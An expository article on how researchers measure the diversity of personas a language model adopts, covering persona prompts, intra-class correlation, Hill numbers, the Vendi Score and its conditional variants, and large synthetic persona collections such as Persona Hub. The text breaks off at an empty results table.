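# Metrics for the diversity of personas a language model will sustain

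## What a persona is and how persona diversity is measured

In research on language models, a persona is a character that a model's replies express, with traits, views and a manner of speaking. The same model can answer a question about taxes as a cheerful assistant, a weary accountant or a pirate, depending on the preceding text. Persona diversity is the number and variety of such characters that a model produces. Social scientists care about it because they use models to stand in for groups of survey respondents. Safety researchers care because a change in persona diversity during training may reveal how training affects the model. There is no standard unit for persona diversity, and much of the difficulty in measuring it is deciding whether two replies come from different characters.

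### Base models, post-training and checkpoints

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each token that could come next:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

To produce text, software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Developers first train the model on a huge body of human writing, so that its probabilities match what people wrote. This stage produces a base model.

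A base model can play many characters because its training text, which includes novels, interviews and forum threads, contains many people with aims and habits of speech. Predicting their next line well requires some model of them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. A sensible continuation depends on David's motives.

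Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a language model is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part. At each point many characters fit the text so far, and each new line rules some out. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot has to "think of" an object, answers yes or no, and finally names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, because the model never settled on one. They offer this as a way to describe behaviour and take no position on whether characters exist as separate things inside the network.

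Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea into a formula. Let c be the conversation so far, u the next utterance, and z the speaker, including the speaker's mood, beliefs and goals. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Sampling an utterance means drawing a speaker who fits the conversation, then drawing something that speaker would say. When the conversation reveals little about the speaker, p(z | c) is broad and the possible utterances are varied.

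Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to imitate example conversations. Preference training follows, often using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies. Reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards replies that pass a check, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. Kang and colleagues argue that because developers want one consistent voice, the personality part of z comes to depend very little on c.

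They compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations. The base models gave human-written turns roughly the same probability per token as their own output, while the post-trained versions gave their own output a much higher probability. That fits the mixture account, but it doesn't measure the number of personas, because a model can also assign human text a low probability because of its spelling or layout.

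A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. Most developers publish only the last one or two. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the intermediate checkpoints of an entire model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The "Think" and "Instruct" lines start from one base model and each go through SFT, DPO and RL stages, while the "RL-Zero" line goes straight from that base model to RL. *Represented but misread* (2026) used these checkpoints and those of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5. In Apertus, RL comes before DPO, which helps separate the effect of a stage from the effect of its place in the sequence.

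### Why researchers count personas

One hypothesis is that reinforcement learning consolidates the many characters a base model simulates into one persistent agent, whose goals carry over from one context to the next. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the alternative, that the model is still a predictor after training on human feedback, which only fixes what its predictions are conditioned on. The paper rates this as plausible but uncertain. Marks and colleagues think post-training mainly refines one character, the Assistant, and leave open whether it also creates agency outside any character. According to *RL creates split personas*, a heavily trained model instead adopts whichever persona earns the most reward in a given setting, so it ends up with several. Counting a model's personas at successive checkpoints would provide evidence on this dispute. The count could fall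 towards one everywhere or only for unprompted replies, or the personas could separate into clusters tied to kinds of task. The count alone could not settle the dispute, because a single agent could in principle play many characters.

### Default, requested and sustained personas

Figures for "persona diversity" can refer to different things. Default behaviour is what a model does when the prompt names no persona. The prompted range is the variety of personas it adopts when asked. A third is how long it keeps up a persona over many turns of conversation. For example, a chat model might answer a hundred ordinary questions in one helpful voice, play a convincing pirate on request, and return to the helpful voice by the tenth turn.

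Post-training may reduce the variety of a model's unprompted answers without narrowing the range of personas it can adopt when prompted. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found that post-trained models still have distinct internal states for hundreds of roles, with the default Assistant as one region among many. A model that can adopt many personas may still fail to sustain them. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* reports that off-the-shelf models often drift from an assigned persona and contradict what they said earlier, which a test of one reply per persona cannot detect.

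### The choices in every measurement

Anyone who measures persona diversity has to choose persona prompts, test questions, a sample size, a way to represent the replies, a diversity index and a reference population. Each choice can change the result.

Persona prompts range from a bare name to a full profile. The minimal baseline in *Persona Generators* (2026) is the single word "John", which approximates how the model behaves with almost no instruction. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,144 profiles with 26 attributes each, including age, occupation, hobbies and political leaning.

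The wording of a persona prompt also matters. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) includes several rewordings of one invented character, a 28-year-old who likes DIY, photography and yoga, and measures how much of the variation in answers each part of the prompt explains. If rewording one character changes the answers as much as switching characters does, then differences in answers between persona prompts are poor evidence of different characters.

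Base models complicate measurement because they do not reliably follow an instruction to play a persona. Xiao and colleagues excluded them for that reason. Kang and colleagues gave base models a plain transcript to continue and gave post-trained models an explicit instruction to continue as the user. Both kinds of model gave usable replies, but any difference between their results includes the effect of the different formats.

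Test questions are useful when different characters would disagree on the answers. Lu and colleagues wrote 240, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", which a diplomatic character and an acerbic one should answer differently. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found on four surveys that persona prompts predicted human answers better where people varied widely than where they mostly agreed. Without a persona, predictions were better where people mostly agreed. A test full of questions that most people answer the same way will probably understate a model's range of personas.

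Many researchers borrow a personality questionnaire. The Big Five scheme describes personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One common inventory for it, the BFI-44, has 44 statements that complete the stem "I see myself as someone who …". Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("disagree strongly") through 3 ("neither agree nor disagree") to 5 ("agree strongly"). The answers are already numeric, and human answers exist for comparison. However, the profiles that Xiao and colleagues use already state a level for each of the five traits, so the questionnaire partly measures what the prompt specified.

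Software draws a language model's tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The temperature setting controls how much they vary. Near 0, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. A single reply per persona is therefore not enough to tell whether two personas differ in character or only by chance. Xiao and colleagues sampled three free-text self-introductions per persona at temperature 0.9.

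**Representation.** Questionnaire answers need no further processing, but free text does. One option is an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The usual comparison between two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 minus this value as one of its distances between persona descriptions. Embeddings work on any text, but they mix voice with topic and length, and *Persona Generators* describes them as noisier than questionnaire answers.

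A person or a second model, called a judge, can also read each reply and assign it a class label. Lu and colleagues had a judge label replies as fully, somewhat or not at all in role. Labels are easy to count, but they omit differences between replies in the same class.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also use activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recorded 4,096 of them per layer at the last token of each persona prompt, before the model had written any reply. Let G be the table of inner products between these states, after subtracting their average. The participation ratio is

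PR = (Σᵢ Gᵢᵢ)² / Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ²

The ratio equals 1 if all the differences between personas lie along one direction, and 10 if they spread evenly over ten. Fine-tuning a Qwen3 model on insecure code lowered the ratio, especially near the output layer. The ratio describes how the model encodes the persona prompts, and some of that encoding may not affect its replies.

Two reasonable diversity indices can rank the same sets of personas in opposite order. Moon and colleagues selected sets of persona descriptions from one pool in two ways, one to maximize coverage and the other to maximize dispersion. Coverage is the share of the pool that lies within a fixed distance of some selected persona, and dispersion is the smallest distance between any two selected personas. The set chosen for coverage covered 90.1% of the pool and had a dispersion of 10.52. The set chosen for dispersion had a dispersion of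 20.98 but covered only 0.5% of the pool, so a few personas can be very different from one another and still represent almost none of the pool.

A diversity index is hard to interpret without a reference population, and people are the obvious choice. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measured the variance in answers that the persona description did not explain. As a fraction of total human variance, this was 0.808 for people, 0.255 for Google's Gemini and 0.147 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. People who fit the same description still differ a great deal, while the models' answers follow mostly from the description. Gemini's total variance was 0.872 of the human total, so a measure of total variance alone would have made its answers look almost as varied as people's.

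### A worked example

Suppose a researcher gives two checkpoints, A and B, three persona prompts and two statements from the BFI-44, and samples each answer three times. These invented ratings come back:

| Persona | "is talkative", checkpoint A | "is talkative", checkpoint B | "is helpful and unselfish with others", both checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retired judge | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
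| Touring drummer | 5, 5, 4 | 5, 1, 5 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Trainee nurse | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |

The statement about helpfulness separates nobody. A questionnaire made up of such items would find no range in either checkpoint.

A and B produced the same nine talkativeness ratings, distributed differently across the personas, so any index that pools the ratings gives them the same score. But in A the judge averages 1.33, the nurse 3 and the drummer 4.67, and repeated ratings of the same persona differ by at most one point. In B the averages are 2, 3.33 and 3.67, and the drummer's ratings range from 1 to 5.

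The intra-class correlation (ICC) puts a number on this:

ICC = (MS_between − MS_within) / (MS_between + (k − 1) MS_within)

k is the number of samples per persona. MS_between is k times the sum of squared gaps between each persona's average and the overall average, divided by the number of personas minus one. MS_within is the sum of squared gaps between each answer and its own persona's average, divided by the number of answers minus the number of personas. For A, MS_between is 8.33, MS_within is 0.22, and the ICC is 0.92. For B, the values are 2.33, 2.22, and 0.02. B's averages differ only about as much as random variation between repeats would make them differ, so only A's ratings are evidence of range.

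Xiao and colleagues applied this formula to seven features of their self-introductions, such as word variety and hedging. Among eight models, Qwen3-4B scored highest, at 0.51. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, scored 0.17, meaning that about 83% of its variation was between repeated samples of the same persona. *Stable Personas* (2026) found nearly the opposite for self-report scores: the assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance and repeated conversations for 6.8%. Much of the difference is probably due to study design. *Stable Personas* compared graded intensities of a persona, which should increase the differences between scores, while a profile listing someone's age and job hardly constrains how often that person hedges.

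Variation within a persona can come from differences between coherent characters as well as from noise. Kang and colleagues point out that a short list of traits fits many different people, so two runs from the same description may produce two different individuals, which they do not count as an error. Checkpoint B's drummer could be two drummers, one chatty and one shy. A researcher can check by leaving each answer in the conversation and asking more questions. The spread comes from coherent characters if the chatty drummer goes on to report a love of parties and the shy one a dislike of them, and from noise if the later answers bear no relation to the first.

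## The Vendi Score and the effective number of personas

Counting the different personas a judge assigns to a model's replies ignores how often each one occurs. A model that plays four characters equally often gets a count of four, and so does a model that plays the Assistant 97 times in a hundred and three other characters once each. Ecologists have the same problem with species, and they usually solve it with the effective number, which is the number of equally common, wholly different types that would be as diverse as the observed mixture.

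### Counting labelled personas

Let pᵢ be the share of replies that carry label i. The Shannon entropy of these shares is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where log is the natural logarithm. H is 0 if every reply has the same label, and log S if S labels are equally common. The exponential turns it back into a number of types:

D = exp(H)

The effective number is 4 for the model with four equally common characters and 1.18 for the model that nearly always plays the Assistant. Once a classifier has labelled a model's replies to people who want advice, the same formula gives an effective number of advice personas.

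Shannon entropy is only one way to weigh rare types against common ones. The Hill numbers are a family of effective numbers with a parameter q, called the order:

D_q = (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 0, the formula gives the number of labels. It is undefined at q = 1, but its limit there is exp(H). At q = 2, it gives 1/Σpᵢ², where Σpᵢ² is the chance that two random draws from the replies have the same label. As q grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

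Suppose that of 100 replies, 70 come from the Assistant, 20 from a teacher, 9 from a pirate and 1 from a judge. Now suppose the judge disappears and the Assistant gives that reply instead.

| Order q | With the judge | Without the judge | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 2.84 | 2.53 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.19 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.86 | 1.81 | 3% |
| ∞ | 1.43 | 1.41 | 1% |

Low orders are better for detecting the loss of a rare persona, but they are also more fragile, since a single labelling mistake could produce the same 25% fall.

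### From labels to similarities

Labeling personas requires awkward decisions, such as whether a retired judge and a retired magistrate are one persona or two. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) replaces the labels with a similarity for each pair of items. For n replies, the researcher chooses a similarity function that equals 1 for identical replies, and fills an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair. The diagonal of K is therefore all ones.

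The next step is to divide K by n and find the eigenvalues of the result. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. The eigenvalues of K/n always add up to 1. None of them is negative as long as the similarity function is positive semidefinite, a technical condition that cosine similarity meets. They can therefore take the place of the label shares in the entropy formula:

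VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Here λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n, and 0 log 0 counts as 0. The score is 1 if all the replies are identical and n if every pair has similarity 0.

Take three personas, two of them much alike:

| | Judge | Magistrate | Drummer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Magistrate | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Drummer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of this table are 1.9 (for what the judge and the magistrate have in common), 0.1 (for the difference between them) and 1 (for the drummer). Dividing by three gives 0.633, 0.033 and 0.333. The corresponding values of −λ log λ are 0.289, 0.113 and 0.366, which add up to 0.769, so the Vendi Score is exp(0.769), or about 2.16. The effective number would be 1.89 if the judge and the magistrate had the same label, and 3 if they had different labels. The Vendi Score falls between the two, without requiring anyone to decide which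 personas count as the same.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) proves that the two approaches agree when the types are clear-cut. If replies with the same label have similarity 1 and all other pairs have similarity 0, the nonzero eigenvalues of K/n are exactly the label shares. The paper uses this result to define a Vendi score for every order q by putting the eigenvalues into the Hill formula. At order 2 the score simplifies to n²/Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ², which can be computed without eigenvalues. This is the participation ratio from the study of insecure-code fine-tuning, except that the study first subtracted the average and did not fix the diagonal at 1.

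### Why not use the average distance?

Average distance between replies is simpler and more common than the Vendi Score, but it can miss repetition. For example, four replies that form two identical pairs, with similarity 0 between the pairs, have an average similarity of 1/3 over the six pairings. Four replies that each have similarity 1/3 to all the others have the same average, but the Vendi Score is 2 for the first set and 3.46 for the second.

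Friedman and Dieng compared eight programs that generate molecules, one of which produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. That program had one of the highest average-distance scores (0.871) but the lowest Vendi Score (250.9).

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 diversity measures. They built series of datasets in which only one property varied: the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them, or how far apart the categories were. They then checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. On sentences from Wikipedia, the Vendi Score's rank correlation with the true order averaged 0.77, compared with 0.88 for Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network. Both did better than average distance on all three properties, and Su and colleagues recommend the Vendi Score as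 the second choice overall.

No measure in the benchmark responded to just one of the three properties. A rise in the Vendi Score could therefore mean that a model plays more characters, that it plays the same ones more evenly, or that they have become more distinct. The benchmark also used encyclopedia topics as its categories, which are probably easier to tell apart with an embedding than characters are.

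Researchers often report both measures. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), for example, uses both to compare Olmo 3 checkpoints. It points out that the two measures are expected to agree when they are calculated from the same similarities, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### The choice of similarity function

Raw Vendi Scores from different embedding models cannot be compared, because each embedding model has its own typical level of similarity between unrelated texts. Suppose a language model gives 100 replies and every pair has a similarity of 0.7. K/100 then has one eigenvalue of 0.703 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.003, and the Vendi Score is about 7.2. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, the score is about 19.4. Two embedding models could easily differ by that much on the same 100 replies.

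Friedman and Dieng showed how much the choice of similarity measure can change the Vendi Score. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, scored 19.50 when the similarities came from a network trained to recognise objects and 3.52 when they came from raw pixels.

Kang and colleagues deal with this by comparing systems only under the same embedding model. Rankings usually change less than raw scores when the embedding model changes. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) recomputed its Vendi Scores with five embedding models, and the same method ranked first with all five. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) measured the diversity of opinions under many prompting set-ups. Switching to either of two other embedding models left the ranking of the set-ups largely unchanged, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.96.

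A stable ranking can still measure the wrong thing. Friedman and Dieng scored sets of five captions that different people had written for the same photograph, using a similarity function based on shared words and phrases. The sets averaged 4.88 out of a possible 5, which means the captions counted as almost completely dissimilar even though they described the same picture.

Persona studies run the same risk. An embedding that mostly encodes topic will place a pirate and an accountant close together if both explain the same tax rule. One that encodes style will separate those two, but may place two plain-spoken people with opposite politics close together. Su and colleagues confirmed that diversity measures fail to detect differences in meaning when the embedding encodes style. A sensible check is whether replies from clearly different personas are less similar than repeated replies from the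 same persona. If they aren't, the score reflects little of the difference between personas.

When some similarities are negative, the Vendi Score can fall as items become less similar. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) placed three points on a circle, used cosine similarity, and moved one point further away from the other two. The Vendi Score fell from 1.941 to 1.916 because two vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions lie on the same line and get a Vendi Score of 1, the same as two identical vectors.

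With cosine similarity, the Vendi Score counts two personas with opposite vectors as one. This rarely matters for sentence embeddings, whose cosines are seldom strongly negative, but it could matter a lot for questionnaires. If a researcher subtracts the midpoint from each rating before taking cosines, a complete introvert and a complete extravert count as one persona because their answers are opposite. A similarity function that runs from 0 to 1 avoids this problem.

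The Vendi Score also doesn't account for what people are like, or even whether a reply makes sense. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can get a high score. A persona study should therefore report fidelity alongside the score.

### What the order does to rare personas

Pasarkar and Dieng wanted a score that is sensitive to rare types. One of their toy examples has four kinds of coloured shape, two of them very rare. The order-1 score is about 3, as if the two rare kinds were one, while lower-order scores are closer to 4.

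A very low order works badly for finding rare personas when members of the same type differ among themselves. Pasarkar and Dieng tested this on simulated shapes of a small molecule, one of which made up about 1% of the sample. Removing that shape clearly changed the scores of order 0.5 and 1 but barely changed those of very low or very high order.

The 100 replies with similarity 0.7 show why. Their one large eigenvalue represents what all the replies share, and the 99 tiny ones represent small differences that could be only in wording.

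| Order q | Score for 100 replies with similarity 0.7 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 39.2 |
| 1 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| ∞ | 1.4 |

At low orders the tiny eigenvalues dominate, so one more rare persona barely changes the score. At high orders only the most common persona matters. Because free-text replies always vary in wording, orders between 0.5 and 1 are more promising for finding rare personas, and order 2 is safer for describing the common ones. The table also shows that a score is close to meaningless unless its order is stated.

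### Sample size

The Vendi Score of n replies cannot exceed n, so twenty replies can score at most 20, however many personas the model can play. With cosine similarity, the score also cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the embeddings, because a 384-dimensional space, for example, has at most 384 directions at right angles to one another.

The score depends on sample size even when it is well below this ceiling. If every pair of replies has similarity 0.7, the same model scores 4.2 with 20 replies, 7.2 with 100 and 14.6 with 1,000.

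Yao's experiment shows how this can distort a comparison of persona prompts. Yao asked seven chat models 100 open-ended questions, with prompts that ranged from no persona to a 150-word biography, and had another model extract the separate opinions from each reply. The models gave an average of 338 opinions per question without a persona and 204 with the biographies. A raw Vendi Score would have favoured the prompts without a persona because they produced more text.

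Yao therefore drew random subsets of equal size 30 times and averaged their scores, a method ecologists call rarefaction. After the same correction, the biographies produced 13% to 61% more clusters of distinct opinions than the prompts without a persona.

Yao also used the Vendi Score to test whether two sets of opinions, A and B, cover different ground:

β = VS(A ∪ B) − w_A VS(A) − w_B VS(B)

Each weight w is a set's share of the opinions. If A and B cover the same range of opinions, β should be near zero. But when Yao split the opinions from a single condition into random halves, β was about 4.0, because sampling noise alone makes the halves look different. Yao subtracted this floor from every result.

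With enough replies the score does settle, and how soon depends on the similarity function. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, proved that for cosine similarity the necessary sample grows in proportion to the length of the embedding. In their test on photographs with embeddings of 768 numbers, the score had nearly settled at 5,000 samples. The other common choice is the Gaussian similarity

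k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With this function the score was still climbing at 20,000 samples, for text as well as images. Larger samples are rarely practical, because the time needed to find the eigenvalues grows with the cube of n.

Ospanov and Farnia propose two remedies. The first keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and divides the remainder equally among them, which reduces the required sample size to the order of t. The second uses the Vendi Score of order 2, whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any similarity function.

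Few persona studies have thousands of replies per condition, so a margin of error is important. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports an order-2 score of 12.0 for 73 websites, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.1 to 15.0. The paper avoids the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement, because the duplicates it creates lower the score. An effective number also always depends on how difference is defined. Sorting the same sites into six types, with leftover sites as types of their own, gave an order-2 effective number of only 6.0.

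### Separating the prompt from chance

The analysis so far has pooled all the replies, which hides whether they vary between personas or within them, as with the talkativeness ratings of checkpoints A and B. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) illustrates the problem with two forests that contain the same species. In one forest the species are mixed within every plot, while in the other each plot has different species. If each persona prompt is a plot, only the second forest resembles a model that changes character on request.

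Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, split the Vendi Score into two factors to deal with this. They build a second similarity table, K_T, for the prompts, alongside the table K_X for the replies. They then multiply the two tables entry by entry, written K_X ⊙ K_T, so that a pair gets a high value only if both its prompts and its replies are similar. With H now standing for the entropy of a table's eigenvalues, the two factors are

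Conditional-Vendi = exp( H(K_X ⊙ K_T / n) − H(K_T / n) )

Information-Vendi = exp( H(K_X / n) + H(K_T / n) − H(K_X ⊙ K_T / n) )

and their product is the ordinary Vendi Score of the replies. Conditional-Vendi measures the variety that remains among replies to similar prompts. Information-Vendi measures how far the replies vary with the prompt.

In a simple example, two models each answer one question twice as a retired judge and twice as a touring drummer. Every reply is either stern or brash. Replies of the same kind have similarity 1, and a stern reply and a brash reply have similarity 0. The two persona prompts also have similarity 0 to each other.

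| | As the judge | As the drummer | Vendi | Conditional-Vendi | Information-Vendi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | stern, stern | brash, brash | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Model B | stern, brash | stern, brash | 2 | 2 | 1 |

For both models, K_T/4 has two eigenvalues of 0.5, so the prompts have an effective number of 2. In model A, the replies match whenever the prompts do, so K_X ⊙ K_T equals K_T. Its effective number is also 2, and Conditional-Vendi is 2/2 = 1. In model B, no two replies share both a prompt and a manner, so K_X ⊙ K_T has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its effective number is 4, and Conditional-Vendi is 4/2 = 2.

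Model B ignores its persona prompts completely, so all of its variety comes from chance, yet its plain Vendi Score equals model A's. MiniMax-M2-Her, the role-play model that Xiao and colleagues tested, is a less extreme real example.

Pooling answers to different questions also makes a model appear to have more personas than it does, even without any randomness. If a model has one fixed voice, its answers about taxes still differ from its answers about gardening, so the plain score rises with every new topic. Kang and colleagues avoid this by computing the score separately for each conversation before combining the results.

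Jalali and colleagues designed Conditional-Vendi to measure the variety a generator adds beyond what its prompts specify. They tested it by having an image generator draw up to ten kinds of animal. Some prompts asked only for "an animal", while others named the species. The plain Vendi Score rose with the number of species in both cases. Conditional-Vendi rose clearly only when the prompts left the species open, because the generator then supplied the variety itself.

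Information-Vendi is usually the more useful factor for measuring the range of personas a model adopts on request, because it captures the effect of the prompt. Conditional-Vendi measures what varies while the persona prompt stays the same, which may be several coherent characters that fit one description or may be noise. Jalali and colleagues found that Conditional-Vendi rose from 45.38 to 49.60 for short stories when they raised the temperature of Meta's Llama 2 from 0.4 to 1.3. More randomness is enough to explain that increase. Default behaviour has no persona prompt to condition on, so the natural measure is the plain Vendi Score for repeated answers to one question.

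Information-Vendi can also mislead when there are few replies per persona. If the researcher treats all persona prompts as wholly different and collects the same number of replies for each, a theorem of Friedman and Dieng implies that Conditional-Vendi is the geometric mean of the personas' separate Vendi Scores. With three replies per persona, none of those scores can exceed 3. If the pooled replies score 30, Information-Vendi is therefore at least 10, even if the persona has no effect on the replies. The researcher can get a baseline by shuffling the persona labels among the replies and recomputing Information-Vendi. Only the excess over this baseline is evidence that the persona affected the replies.

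Graded similarities between prompts make better use of small samples, but the estimate then converges very slowly. Its convergence depends on the product of the prompt and reply embeddings' dimensions, which is about 262,000 when each has 512. In Jalali and colleagues' tests, Conditional-Vendi had not converged at 25,000 samples, though a truncated version and an order-2 version converged before 15,000. Three replies from each of Xiao and colleagues' 1,144 profiles give only about 3,400 samples.

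Even a reliable excess may be superficial. If a model opens with "As a retired judge" and then gives its usual answer, the text and its embedding will still vary with the prompt. Yao's extraction step removes such self-descriptions and keeps only statements that someone could agree or disagree with. This preserves differences in views but discards much of a character's manner of speaking.

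## Large collections of synthetic personas as test prompts

All of these indices depend on which persona prompts the researcher uses. A few dozen handwritten prompts cover only the characters their author thought of, so many researchers draw prompts from large collections written by language models, the biggest of which have more than a billion entries.

### Persona Hub

In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) describe how they built Persona Hub at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They gave a language model texts from RedPajama v2, a public dataset of web pages, and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. From a clinical guideline on injections for children, for example, the model generated the persona of a pediatric nurse.

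This method tends to miss people who are hard to find on the web, such as children and beggars. Ge and colleagues therefore also asked the model who has a close relationship with each persona, and repeated this step six times. For the nurse, the model named a child with a chronic illness, a colleague and a medical supplier.

The result was billions of descriptions, many of them nearly identical. A first filter compared the sets of words A and B in two descriptions:

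J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is the number of words two personas share divided by the number of distinct words in the pair. "A retired judge who likes sailing" and "a retired judge who likes golf" share five of seven words, so J is 0.71. The filter removed near-duplicates only when J was above 0.9, so it would keep both judges. A second filter removed personas whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9. After a further quality check, 1,015,863,523 personas remained.

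That figure is a count of texts. A model may play far fewer distinct characters from them, because distinct descriptions are easy to produce. Thirty yes-or-no attributes, for example, have more than a billion combinations. *MatrAIx* (2026) reached 8.3 billion records using 1,290 attributes.

Ge and colleagues built Persona Hub to make training data. They had GPT-4 write 1.09 million maths problems, each for a different persona, and trained a small Qwen2 model on most of them. It scored 64.9% on MATH, a test of competition problems, compared with 49.6% for Qwen's own chat version. For this purpose, a persona only has to supply a new topic. For example, a persona who studies chemical reactions led to a problem about reaction rates, which doesn't depend on the persona's character.

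### Nemotron-Personas and DeepPersona

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025) starts from US Census data instead of web pages. According to NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, a statistical model draws each person's age, education, occupation, marital status and location together, because independent draws would produce impossible people, such as a three-year-old surgeon. The software also draws a level for each Big Five personality trait. A language model then writes the person's skills, goals and hobbies, followed by several short descriptions of the person.

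NVIDIA has since added other countries. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) notes that NVIDIA counts seven million personas in the Korean set, which has one million records with seven descriptions each. The seven descriptions cover one person's work, sports, travel and so on, so anyone who samples descriptions instead of records can draw the same person twice.

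Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepPersona*, aimed for more detail per person. They extracted personal attributes from more than 62,000 question-and-answer pairs from chatbot conversations and merged them into a tree with 8,496 nodes. One branch runs from lifestyle to food preference to vegan. To build a persona, their software takes age, gender, occupation and location from fixed tables, because a language model tends to choose majority-culture defaults. It then samples further attributes from the tree, half of them closely related to the core ones, 30% less related and 20% remote. A language model fills in each value based on the profile so far. A finished profile has about 200 attributes.

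### From a collection to a measurement

To test a model with a collection, a researcher draws personas at random, asks the model the same questions several times under each one, and computes an index over the replies. The baseline is the same number of replies without a persona.

The number of personas drawn limits what the test can detect. If a share p of the collection would bring out some rare character, n random draws will miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1% of the personas would bring it out, 100 draws will miss it 37% of the time, and reducing that to below 5% takes about 300 draws.

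The prompt must also make clear whether the persona describes the model or the user. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) drew random Nemotron personas to describe the user and asked a model about the same political topics with each one. It tested whether the facts in a reply depend on who is asking, so it treated variation across personas as a fault.

Results from different sets of personas are not comparable. Moon and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 4 open-ended questions and computed the Vendi Score of 50 replies per question. The score was 1.39 without a persona, 2.17 with random personas from a subset of Persona Hub, and 2.81 with personas that a search procedure had made as unusual as possible. When the task was to list ten nouns, random personas raised the score only from 1.79 to 1.83. A comparison of checkpoints therefore needs to use the same personas and questions for each one.

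### Do detailed personas make the wording more varied?

Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting*, tested the claim that Persona Hub produces diverse text. They measured lexical diversity, the variety of words and phrases, in five ways:

- **Compression ratio** is the size of the text divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a lower ratio means more variety.
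- **Part-of-speech compression ratio** is the same calculation after replacing each word with its grammatical type, which detects repeated sentence patterns.
- **N-gram diversity** adds up the shares of distinct sequences among all sequences of one, two, three and four words. Higher is more varied.
- **Self-repetition** measures how often long word sequences recur in different replies. Lower is more varied.
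- **Homogenization** is the average similarity between replies according to a language model's embeddings. Lower is more varied.

The first comparison was between instructions that models had written for Persona Hub personas and instructions written by people. The two synthetic datasets were less diverse on all five measures. Their compression ratios, for example, were 2.84 and 3.20, against 2.58 and 2.47 for the human ones. The comparison included no synthetic dataset made without personas, so it doesn't show whether personas helped.

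The main experiment used 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas from Persona Hub. Each persona had a fine version, such as "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers", and a coarse version with only the first clause, "a PR manager". The models answered every prompt as every persona, and also without a persona. In half the conditions, the prompt included a word limit based on the length of a human answer, because longer texts usually contain more repetition.

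To score a condition, Kambhatla and colleagues gave each of the 100 prompts a different persona, computed the measures over the 100 replies, and averaged over 100 random pairings (three for homogenization). These are the results for the two larger models:

| Replies from | Compression | Part-of-speech compression | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition | Homogenization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
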